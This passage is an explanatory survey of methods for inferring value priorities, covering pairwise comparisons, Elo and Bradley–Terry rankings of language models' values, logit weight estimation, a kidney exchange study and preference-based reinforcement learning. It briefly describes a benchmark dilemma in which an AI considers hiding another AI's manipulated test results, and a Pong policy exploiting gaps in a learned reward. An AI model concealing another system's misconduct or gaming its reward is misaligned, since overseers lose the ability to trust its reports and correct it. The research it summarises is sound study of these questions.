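Thurstone's students said which offence was worse but not by how much. In the 1970s, the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process, in which a person compares each pair of values and says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone says that safety is 3 times as important as comfort, comfort is 2 times as important as cost, and safety is 5 times as important as cost. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals.

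| | Safety | Comfort | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Comfort | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Cost | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

Each value's weight is the cube root of the product of the three entries in its row, divided by the total of the three cube roots so that the weights add up to 1. The cube root for safety is that of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47, and the three roots total 3.80, so safety's weight is 0.65. Saaty's own method takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector. The two methods give the same weights for three values but can differ slightly for longer lists.

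The three answers are slightly inconsistent. If safety is 3 times as important as comfort and comfort is 2 times as important as cost, safety should be 6 times as important as cost, but the person said 5. Saaty measured such inconsistency with the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of values n when the answers are consistent and exceeds it otherwise. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). Dividing it by the average index of tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three values, gives the consistency ratio. Saaty's rule of thumb is to ask again if the ratio exceeds 0.10. In the example, λ is 3.004 and the ratio is 0.003. If the person had called safety and cost equally important, λ would be 3.37 and the ratio 0.32.

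People whose judgements are coherent can still fail the check. Suppose someone thinks safety is 5 times as important as comfort, and comfort 5 times as important as cost. They should then say that safety is 25 times as important as cost, but the scale stops at 9. If they answer 9, the ratio comes out just above 0.10. Passing the check doesn't make the weights correct either, since a person can be consistent about numbers that mean little to them.

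The deeper difficulty is what the numbers mean. The process also scores the options on each value, and in its original form it turns these promotion scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and cost 0.4. Car X is three times as good as car Y on safety, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Car Y is four times as good on cost, so X gets 0.2 and Y gets 0.8. X wins overall by 0.53 to 0.47. If a third car, Z, is added that is exactly like X on both values, X and Z get 0.32 each, and Y wins with 0.35.

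Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published a reversal of this kind in 1983. Nobody's values changed, but X's safety share fell from 0.75 to 0.43, while Y's cost share fell only from 0.80 to 0.67. Dividing each score by the best score on the list, instead of by the total, prevents the reversal in this example by fixing the scale that the weight of 0.6 applies to. The person who gave the weights was never told what that scale was.

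### Dilemmas as contests

An indirect design asks a person to choose between two options that promote different values, instead of asking which value is more important. Each question describes a dilemma. The chosen option counts as a win for its value, and the wins across many dilemmas produce a ranking. The person never sees the list of values, so they cannot just name the one that sounds best.

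Some studies turn the wins into scores with the Bradley–Terry model and others with Elo ratings, which chess federations use. Elo ratings start equal and change after each contest by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose privacy and care both start at 1,000, with K at 32. Privacy wins the first dilemma and moves to 1,016, while care drops to 984. Care then wins the second. Because care was rated lower, it gains 17.5 points for this win and finishes at 1,001.5, against 998.5 for privacy. Each value has won once, but care is ahead because its win came later. Recent games may deserve more weight when rating a chess player, but the order of dilemmas in a file is arbitrary. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) gives this dependence on order as a reason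 to fit a Bradley–Terry model as well. That model would score privacy and care equally.

### Rankings of language models' values

Researchers have applied this design on a large scale to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can answer thousands of dilemmas. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test that ranks 16 values using 3,000 dilemmas written by a language model. The values are drawn from principles published by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated test results while developing treatments that do help dying patients, and must decide whether to hide the manipulation in a report. An option can stand for several values, so a single choice may count as a win for truthfulness over both collaboration and protection.

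The team tested more than 20 models and ranked the values by Elo rating. Privacy came first or second in every company's flagship model, while creativity, adaptability and learning were near the bottom. The models differed most clearly on care, which was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference to how it ranked the values.

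Chiu and colleagues also asked two models directly which of two named values mattered more. The resulting rankings had a slightly negative correlation with those from dilemmas (−0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. The team considers the dilemma rankings more reliable because they were more consistent across settings such as healthcare and education than the direct rankings were across five wordings of the question. For Claude, agreement was 0.76 for the dilemmas and 0.55 for the direct questions, where 1 is perfect. However, the two tests differ, because one varies the subject of the dilemmas and the other varies the wording of the question. Better evidence for the dilemma rankings comes from a separate test of resistance to harmful requests. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher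 tended to do better on this test (a correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to do worse (−0.48).

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used a far longer list of values in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated over 410,000 requests that each bring two of them into conflict. They also wrote versions of each request slanted towards one value or the other. Twelve models answered, and another model graded each answer from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The team counted how often each model's answers expressed a kind of value distinctively, but did not rank the values. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility, Gemini for emotional depth and OpenAI's models for efficiency.

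A researcher who signs as Tim on the forum LessWrong later fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 43,960 of these requests, separately for each language model, with an extra term for slanted wording. In its simplest form such a model is

log-odds of i over j = s_i − s_j + bz,

where z is 1 if the wording favours i, −1 if it favours j and 0 if it is neutral, and b measures how far the language model gives way to the slant. Without this term, a value that happened to appear in many favourable wordings would rank too high.

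Tim tested the scores on requests left out of the fit. The scores predicted the winner 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The data are sparse, which is one reason for caution. There are about 3,300 values, so each appears in only 27 comparisons on average, and fewer than 1% of possible pairs are ever compared. The requests are also the ones on which the twelve models disagreed most, so the scores describe contested cases rather than ordinary use.

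Counting wins can also mislead. In one request, a volunteer on a police investigation asks how to recover deleted files, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and its answer received a grade of 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. If the higher grade wins, legal justice counts as the winner even though the answer went against both values.

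### Freedom or safety, and how much of each?

All these designs face the objection that a question like "Freedom or safety?" has no definite answer unless it specifies how much of each is at stake. Most people would accept having to wear a seat belt for a large gain in safety but would refuse a lifelong curfew for a tiny one. Thurstone's offences have the same problem, since larceny could mean stealing a loaf of bread or a family's savings. People have to imagine the amounts, so their answers mix how much they care about a value with how much of it they suppose is usually at stake.

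A dilemma describes how much is at stake for each value, but a count of wins leaves that information out. The driver with weights (2, 1) in the earlier example takes the highway, which would count as a win for sustainability even though the driver gives efficiency more weight. If the highway gained only 0.5 on sustainability instead of 0.8, the same driver would go through the city, which would count as a win for efficiency.

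When allowed to, language models often decline to choose between values given only by name. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LitmusValues comparison with 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Depending on the model, these made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers about named values. When the team ranked the values using only the remaining answers, the rankings agreed much better with forced choices in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, agreement rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But many models also avoided choosing in the dilemmas when allowed to, even though the dilemmas spelled out the circumstances. So models cannot be declining to choose between named values only because the questions don't state amounts of each value.

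One reply to the objection is to balance the stakes. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used several language models as judges to check that the two sides of its own dilemmas conflict, that both are comparably defensible and that the wording favours neither. These checks can remove lopsided cases, such as a minor inconvenience set against a death.

Exact balance is harder to achieve. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two moral violations. The violations covered seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, and the team sorted them into six bands by how severe people had rated them. Within a band, ratings could still differ by about one point on a five-point scale, and the violations of physical care were more severe than those of loyalty in every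 band. When the team averaged all the answers, four of the five models ranked physical care first and loyalty last. This ranking may reflect the models' priorities, or the models may have picked the more severe act.

If raters judge a betrayal and an injury equally wrong, their ratings already include the importance they give to loyalty and to physical care. A judge who shared their priorities would be indifferent between the two acts. Someone who consistently judges the betrayal worse must care more about loyalty, relative to physical care, than the raters do. Even perfectly balanced dilemmas can therefore compare one person's priorities with another's, but they cannot produce a ranking that is independent of the raters.

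Uneven stakes cancel out over many dilemmas only if neither value systematically has more at stake. Suppose a person's priorities give freedom an advantage of 1 over safety in log-odds, and the stakes add 3 in half the dilemmas and subtract 3 in the other half. The person then chooses freedom in 98% of the first half and 12% of the second, or 55% overall. The order is right, but the fitted gap is 0.2 instead of 1. If the stakes instead favour safety by 1.5 in every dilemma, the person chooses freedom only 38% of the time, and more dilemmas of the same kind will make the wrong order look more certain.

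Averaging can also produce a ranking that none of the separate sets of answers contains. Wasson and colleagues tested each model on 12 sets, one for each combination of severity band and order of the two violations. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted any single ranking of the principles, even when the higher principle had to win only half the time or more. Reversing the order of the violations changed the ranking, or which principles broke it, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet the averaged answers of four models gave tidy and very similar rankings, and for three of those models the averaged ranking matched none of the underlying sets. Step-by-step reasoning, which the team did not use, might have made the answers steadier. Averaging over the order of presentation is reasonable, because order should not matter, but averaging over severity is harder to defend, because a person may sensibly rank loyalty above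 fairness in small matters and below it in grave ones.

The remaining option is to rank values within one context, where the amounts at stake vary less. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. They sorted the values behind the options into four groups and calculated how often each group won against the others. Growth beat connection in every forum, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum. But security won more often in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum, and growth won less often. The models may have had different priorities in the two forums, or security may have meant personal safety in one and a steady salary in the other. Separate rankings at least show this difference, whereas a pooled ranking would depend on how many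 posts came from each forum.

A context also has to be narrower than a subject area. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed ten models in conflicts between Schwartz's values, then repeated the same conflicts but told the models to choose immediately because delay would cause a systemic failure. In the answers of all ten models, security became more prominent and hedonism less so.

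Methods that estimate value weights answer the objection more directly by stating the amounts, but priorities still depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' rankings of 50 outcomes, including specific sums of money, across five deployment settings. The rankings were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which a model traded money against human life typically differed by a factor of 1.89 between the settings where it was highest and lowest.

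## Inferring value weights from choices between options

A count of wins ignores how much of each value the options offer. An analyst can use those amounts by replacing an item's single score in the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of its promotion scores. If option e has promotion scores A_1(e) to A_m(e) on m values, its overall score is

s(e) = w_1A_1(e) + … + w_mA_m(e),

and the probability that a person picks e over another option f is

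P(e over f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_1d_1 + … + w_md_m))),

where d_k = A_k(e) − A_k(f) is the difference between the options on value k. The analyst knows the differences and looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to score differences.

The regression has no constant term, because swapping e and f must change a probability of p to 1 − p. If respondents tend to favour whichever option they see first, the analyst can add a term for the order. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes such a term in a study of AI agents that choose between simulated ways of running a hospital emergency department. Each option has two outcomes, and the ratio of their fitted weights gives the agent's rate of exchange between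 the outcomes. The study also compares the model's predictions with predictions from presentation order alone. If the model did no better, its weights would not be worth interpreting.

The weighted sum needs far fewer numbers than a separate score for every item. Fifty routes have 49 free gaps between them, but a model with two values has only two weights, and it can score a route that nobody has compared. The model does assume that the sum is right. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the sum has to be linear only in the features that the analyst chooses, not in the raw attributes, which makes this assumption less restrictive. If the tenth minute saved matters less to a driver than the first, the analyst can use the square root of the time saved. But the analyst has to think of this transformation, and the grounding then contains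 a judgement about the driver as well as a fact about the route.

### What a single choice reveals

In the two-route example, let w be efficiency's share of the total weight, so that sustainability's share is 1 − w. Switching from e1 to e2 loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability, so the difference in favour of e2 is

−0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 1.1w.

This is positive when w is below 0.727. If a driver who never makes mistakes picks e2, we learn only that w is below 0.727. That range includes drivers who care only about sustainability and drivers who give efficiency 70% of the weight, so we can't tell which value comes first. To find out with one question, a researcher would have to offer a choice between equal gains, such as 0.5 more efficiency or 0.5 more sustainability, which divides the possible weights at w = 0.5.

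Drivers make mistakes, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose that, before the choice, every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If an error-free driver picks e2, the probability that sustainability has the greater weight rises from 50% to 69%. If the driver instead follows the choice model above, with weights that add up to 1, the probability rises only to 56%.

The same geometry applies to any number of values. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats the weights as a direction in a space with one dimension per value. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. With three values and weights that add up to 1, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. Suppose someone gives up 1 unit of efficiency for 2 units of comfort, with sustainability unchanged. Comfort's weight must then be more than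 half of efficiency's. This rules out a third of the triangle but none of the six possible orderings of the three values.

Some answers do not cut the triangle. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow only positive weights, so everyone should choose a route that is better on every value, and the choice reveals nothing about priorities. If someone rejects such a route, they have made a mistake or care about something missing from the list. Mistakes matter because, in the terms of *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), only a true preference guarantees that the analyst keeps the side containing the right weights. Treating a single wrong answer as a clean cut can permanently discard those weights. The choice model avoids this by making weights on the rejected side less plausible without excluding them.

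### Separating priority from consistency

Weights of (2/3, 1/3) and (2, 1) rank every pair of routes identically but give different choice probabilities. With the first set, e2 scores 0.067 higher than the alternative and is chosen with probability 0.517. With the second, it scores 0.2 higher and is chosen with probability 0.550. With weights of (20, 10), the probability would be 0.88. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistently the driver chooses the better route, not how they rank the values. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* explains that choices determine only the products of the scale and the weights, so an analyst who wants weights that add up to 1 has to estimate the scale separately.

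We cannot separate the two things using only one pair of routes, however often the driver answers. Suppose a driver picks e2 over e1 55% of the time. The table shows three sets of weights that all predict this, and what each predicts for a second pair, in which one route is better by 0.5 on efficiency and worse by 0.4 on sustainability.

| Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Efficiency's share | Chooses e2 over e1 | Chooses the more efficient route in the second pair |
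|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| (2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| (10, 4) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about efficiency and chooses almost at random, while the driver in the last row is very consistent but finds e1 and e2 nearly equal. Their choices on the second pair distinguish them. If a driver picks e2 in 55 of 100 comparisons, and the more efficient route of the second pair in 65 of 100, the fitted weights are 2.06 and 1.02.

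These 200 answers establish the ordering of the two weights better than their ratio. The 95% interval for the difference between the weights is 0.29 to 1.78, so efficiency has the larger weight in these units, but the interval for their ratio is 1.3 to 5.4. The model uses only the differences between the routes, so instead of asking the same question a hundred times, a researcher can use a hundred pairs of different routes that share the same differences. This prevents the driver from repeating a remembered answer.

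As with single scores, the overall size of the weights is a poor basis for comparing people. Someone with fitted weights of (4, 2) trades off the two values at the same rate as someone with (2, 1). Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model get smaller weights on everything in it.

### Units and ranges

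The ratio of the weights stays the same when the driver's consistency changes, but it changes with the units of the scores. Suppose the analyst multiplies all the efficiency scores by ten, as if measuring time in smaller units. The scores become −18 for e1 and −21 for e2. To keep the driver's totals at −5.6 and −5.4, the weights have to change from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1). Efficiency's share falls from two thirds to one sixth, and sustainability now appears to come first, although the driver would make exactly the same choices. A value priority ordering inferred from fitted weights therefore depends partly on the measuring scale.

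A common remedy is to scale each value to the range covered by the available options. A 2024 guide from the UK government, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends a version called swing weighting. On each criterion, the best option scores 100 and the worst scores 0. A group then decides which swing from worst to best matters most, gives it a weight of 100, and weights the other swings relative to it. According to the guide, the weights must not reflect importance alone. A family buying a car may regard safety as vital, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it should get a low weight in that decision.

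For weights fitted from choices, the adjustment multiplies each weight by the range of its scores. For e1 and e2, the ranges are 0.3 on efficiency and 0.8 on sustainability, so weights of (2, 1) become 0.6 and 0.8. With the larger efficiency scores, the efficiency range is 3 and its weight is 0.2, which again gives 0.6. The adjusted weights no longer depend on the units, and sustainability ranks first in both cases.

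The priority ordering now depends on the options. Suppose the map also shows a slow country road that scores −3.1 on efficiency and −1.2 on sustainability. The driver with weights (2, 1) would never take it, because its total is −7.4. But adding it widens the range of efficiency from 0.3 to 1.3, which raises efficiency's adjusted weight to 2.6 and puts efficiency first. It is better for the analyst to fix a reference range in advance, such as the range over all routes that drivers in the city normally use. In their simulated road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each kind of cost by its total on the costliest path. When people are asked for weights directly, they tend to adjust them too little when the range changes. Fitting the weights and calculating the adjustment also avoids this problem.

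Exchange rates avoid the choice of range. Weights of (2, 1) mean that the driver would accept 2 extra units of fuel to save 1 unit of time. After the change of units, the driver would accept 0.2 units of fuel to save one of the new, smaller units of time, which is the same trade. If cost is among the values, the analyst can state every rate in money. EPFL's software tutorial *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification* does this by fixing the weight on cost at −1. Each other weight is then the number of francs a person would pay for one more unit of that attribute, and the program estimates the scale separately.

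Exchange rates are the most faithful summary of what choices reveal, but they are not a ranking of values. To turn "2 units of fuel for 1 unit of time" into "efficiency matters more", someone has to decide what amounts of fuel and time to compare. Rates are also hard to interpret when a value has no natural unit, because few people can picture 0.3 of a point on a fairness scale the way they can picture ten minutes.

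### Values that rise and fall together

Suppose every pair of routes differs exactly half as much in sustainability as in efficiency, because the slower roads also burn more fuel. If the efficiency difference is d, a driver with weights of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability sees a total difference of 2d + 0.5d = 2.5d. A second driver, who cares only about sustainability and gives it a weight of 5, also gets 2.5d. So does a third, who cares only about efficiency and gives it a weight of 2.5. All three therefore choose identically. Their choices determine only the efficiency weight plus half the sustainability weight, so more choices between such routes would not distinguish the drivers.

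In practice the correlation is rarely perfect, so the software still returns estimates, but imprecise ones. In linear regression with two inputs, a correlation of 0.9 between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5. A correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50. Logistic regression is roughly similar, so a researcher would need about five or fifty times as many choices for the same precision. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could not always recover the weights of their simulated drivers in a road network where fuel and travel time were correlated.

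Imprecise weights can still predict choices well. The three drivers above would all make the same choices wherever time and fuel keep their usual relation, so a navigation program could serve them without knowing which driver has which preferences. Once they buy electric cars, which use little energy in slow traffic, their choices will start to differ, and the program will have no basis for telling their preferences apart.

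Leaving one of the correlated values off the list doesn't help, because the remaining one absorbs its weight. The UK guide advises against dropping a correlated criterion unless there is a clear causal link. A researcher who writes the options can avoid the correlation by varying the values independently, so that each level of one value appears equally often with each level of the others. With three values at two levels each, all eight combinations achieve this, though four well-chosen ones are enough. This control is a major advantage of asking questions over observing behaviour, because researchers can't control how the values are correlated on real roads. But the combinations have to be believable. If a survey describes a route through a traffic jam that uses hardly any fuel, respondents may mentally correct the description and answer about a different route.

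### Considerations missing from the list

A missing value can distort the fitted weights in two ways, and the sociologist Carina Mood (2009), in *Logistic Regression*, gives a formula that covers both. Let w_o be the weight of the omitted value, and let g be the average change in its score difference for each unit of difference on a listed value k. Then the fitted weight on k is approximately

(w_k + g·w_o) × √(3.29 / (3.29 + w_o²v)),

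where v is the variance in the omitted value that the listed ones do not account for, and 3.29 is the variance of the model's logistic error.

Leaving out a value can bias the estimated weights of values correlated with it. Suppose a driver's true weights are 2 for efficiency, 1 for sustainability and 1.5 for safety, but the analyst leaves out safety. If greener routes also tend to be safer, by 0.8 units of safety for each unit of sustainability, then sustainability's apparent weight is 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2. If safety has no relation to efficiency, efficiency's weight stays at 2. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the driver puts sustainability first.

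Omitted attributes can also distort estimates from real purchases. *Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* examines how households choose between cable, satellite and aerial television. Correcting for attributes missing from the data substantially increases the estimated response to price. This is probably because the more expensive services are better in ways the data don't record, so customers who pay for quality seem to care little about price.

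The square root in Mood's formula shrinks the weights even when the omitted value has no correlation with the listed ones. In her artificial data on university entrance, the coefficient for intelligence test scores is 0.80 if the model omits sex and 0.99 if it includes it, although the two are uncorrelated. In *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, Cramer (2006) simulated omitting a factor as influential as the listed one, and the listed factor's coefficient fell from 1 to 0.66. This distortion is much less harmful because it shrinks all the listed weights by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. In the driver's case, it would scale down both 2.2 and 2 without changing their order. However, a person with a low estimated choice consistency may be choosing very consistently based on something the analyst never measured, rather than choosing carelessly.

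Researchers can reduce both effects by describing more of the options' features, or by telling respondents that the options are equal in every other way. Neither step eliminates them completely. Someone who reads that a route passes through the city centre may assume it is dangerous, even if the question never mentions safety.

### The kidney exchange study

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) covers the full procedure, from collecting attributes to using the weights in an algorithm. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie, and the team wanted to break these ties in line with public judgement.

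The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 mentions in favour and general health had 44. Having dependents came next with 18. The researchers gave each of the top three characteristics two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

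The eight patient profiles covered every combination of the three characteristics, which kept the characteristics uncorrelated. A new group of 289 people then each judged all 28 pairs of profiles, choosing which patient should receive a single kidney. Half of them saw each pair in reverse order. The team fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to these 8,092 answers in two ways. The first fit gave each profile a separate strength, and the second, the weighted-sum model, used only the three characteristics. The table scales both so that the top profile has a strength of 1. Its last column lists alternative numbers that the team used in a later simulation.

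| Patient | Separate strengths | From three characteristics | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rare drinking, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 | 0.999 |
| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | 0.103 | 0.132 | 0.998 |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 0.070 | 0.089 | 0.997 |
| 30, frequent drinking, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.996 |
| 70, rare drinking, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
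| 70, frequent drinking, healthy | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.994 |
| 70, frequent drinking, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.993 |

(The published table appears to list the strengths from characteristics in a different order from the profiles beside them. The order here is the one in which they multiply as the model requires.)

Three weights reproduce the order of all eight profiles, which is good evidence for the weighted sum in this case. Being 70 instead of 30 lowers a patient's log-odds of being preferred by 2.4, frequent drinking by 2.0 and skin cancer by 1.2. The fit isn't perfect, because the weighted sum implies the same odds of preferring a healthy patient to one who differs only in having had cancer, 3.4 to 1, at every age and drinking level, while the separate strengths give odds that vary between 2.9 and 4.2 to 1.

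The ranking of the weights also depends on how far apart the compared values are. Age has the largest weight, but the two ages are 40 years apart. If each year counts equally, patients aged 30 and 50 would differ by only 1.2, and age would drop to last place, just below skin cancer. Freedman and colleagues warn that the greater weight on drinking than on cancer may not carry over to other behaviours and illnesses.

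The study ranks patients but does not rank the values behind people's choices. Someone who favours the 30-year-old may want the kidney to give as many years of life as possible, or may think it fair that everyone should have the chance to grow old. Someone who gives lower priority to a heavy drinker may hold them responsible for their illness, or may expect the transplant to fail. To infer value weights, the team would have needed a grounding, with scores for how far giving the kidney to each patient promotes benefit, fairness and responsibility. Even then, if those scores were sums over the three characteristics, the answers could determine at most three value weights, and a fourth value could not be separated from the others.

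The team then simulated a kidney exchange over five years, 20 times for each way of breaking ties. With or without priorities, about 61.7% of patients found a match. Without priorities, the rate was roughly the same for every profile. When the algorithm broke ties using the separate strengths, it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient, because other pairs usually found a match anyway.

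The matches hardly changed when the team replaced the strengths with the evenly spaced numbers or with other sets of numbers in the same order. The ordering of the profiles therefore mattered far more than the exact weights, which is encouraging because an ordering is easier to learn. The team ran this test because a strength of 1 against 0.236 means only that few people would choose the second patient over the top one. It doesn't mean that saving the top patient is four times as important.

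The finding depends on the weights being used only to break ties between sets of equal size, a limit set because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients. Even in a tie, the choice of weights can change who is saved. With the separate strengths, the top and bottom profiles together have a higher total (1.003) than the second and third (0.339), while with the evenly spaced numbers the second and third have the higher total (1.997 against 1.993). Such cases must have been rare or unimportant in the simulations. If the weights were also used to compare sets of different sizes, the results would differ drastically. With the separate strengths, the algorithm would save one patient with the top profile ahead of seven patients, one with each of the other profiles, because those seven strengths add up to only 0.48. With the evenly spaced numbers, two patients would always outweigh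 one.

An ordering of the characteristics would still not have been enough to rank the patients. Age has a weight of 2.4, less than the 3.3 for drinking and cancer combined, so a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranks above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer. If the weight on age were 3.5, age would still come first, drinking second and cancer third, but the 30-year-old would rank above the 70-year-old.

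## Comparing trajectories, and the relation to preference-based reinforcement learning

A person can read the patient profiles in the kidney study at a glance, but a drive or a firefighter's shift unfolds over many steps. Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In a drive, the states might be road segments, the actions turns, and the reward minus the fuel burned. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

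For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward function. A programmer can score a chess game by who wins, but has no obvious formula for scoring how considerately a car is driven. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits the reward function to people's comparisons of trajectories.

### Learning a reward from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. A simulated robot or game-playing program produces trajectories by following its current policy. The software shows a person two clips of these trajectories, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The software then trains a neural network to predict a reward for each step that fits all the answers so far. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm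 trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, and the updated policy produces new trajectories to compare.

The choice model is Bradley–Terry, and each clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three steps of clip A, and 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 for those of clip B. The sums are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.73. If the person picks B, training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. A single answer doesn't show which step mattered, and the network can learn this only as similar steps appear in many clips. Because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, the team also assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

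With 700 human answers for each task, the simulated robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 answers and the results were mixed; in Qbert, the program never got past the first level. The method's main appeal is for behaviour that has no ready-made reward. For example, the team taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers, given in less than an hour.

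The comparisons have to continue during training. When the team collected them all at the start, the reward function covered only behaviour seen early on, and the policy then exploited the gaps. A program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly.

### One reward or one for each value

Value learning can use the same comparisons, the same choice model and the same loss, but it needs a different result. The robot's reward network turns an observation and an action into one number, which is enough to train a backflip. If the network scored drives, the number would not show how much of a low score was due to danger and how much to discomfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the paper with the two routes, adapt Christiano's procedure to learn a separate reward function for each value. A person's reward for a step is then the weighted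 sum

w_1R_1(s, a) + … + w_mR_m(s, a),

where R_k(s, a) is the promotion score of action a in state s on value k. Adding this up over a drive gives the same total as adding up each value's scores first and then applying the weights. An analyst who already has the grounding can therefore fit the weights to comparisons of whole drives by logistic regression, exactly as for options. No policy is necessary, unless someone also wants a program that drives.

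A reward that works well for training can still give a misleading picture of someone's values. With 1,400 simulated answers for each task, Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggest that the network had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success. This speeds up training because the agent gets credit earlier. But in a study of drivers, the same effect could make someone who only wants to arrive on time appear to value being on the motorway.

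Contrastive preference learning, which *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts, makes values harder to read. It trains a policy directly on the comparisons and never fits a reward function, so there are no weights to inspect. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes values partly readable. People compare two clips and label the reasons for their choice, and the network learns to predict both the reward and the reasons. The labels show which considerations mattered in a choice, but the reward is still a single number, so it doesn't show how much of one consideration would make up for the loss of another.

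### Summed reward or regret

Christiano's choice model assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards the agent collects during it. Critics object that people also consider where the agent ends up. Suppose two cars are each five blocks from their destination. Each block driven gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and arriving within six steps gives 10. Over the first three steps, one car drives three blocks towards the destination and the other stands still.

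| | Reward so far | Best reward still possible | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove three blocks | −3 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Stood still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The car that moved needs two more blocks, so it can still earn 10 − 2 = 8. The car that stood still can no longer arrive in time, but its summed reward is higher by 3. The model therefore predicts that only 5% of answers will favour the car that moved, although most people would surely favour it.

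Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, which measures how far a trajectory falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end)),

where V(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. At the start of the example, V is 10 − 5 = 5. The car that moved has lost none of this, and the car that stood still has lost all of it. The Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret as the score, predicts that 99% of answers will favour the car that moved.

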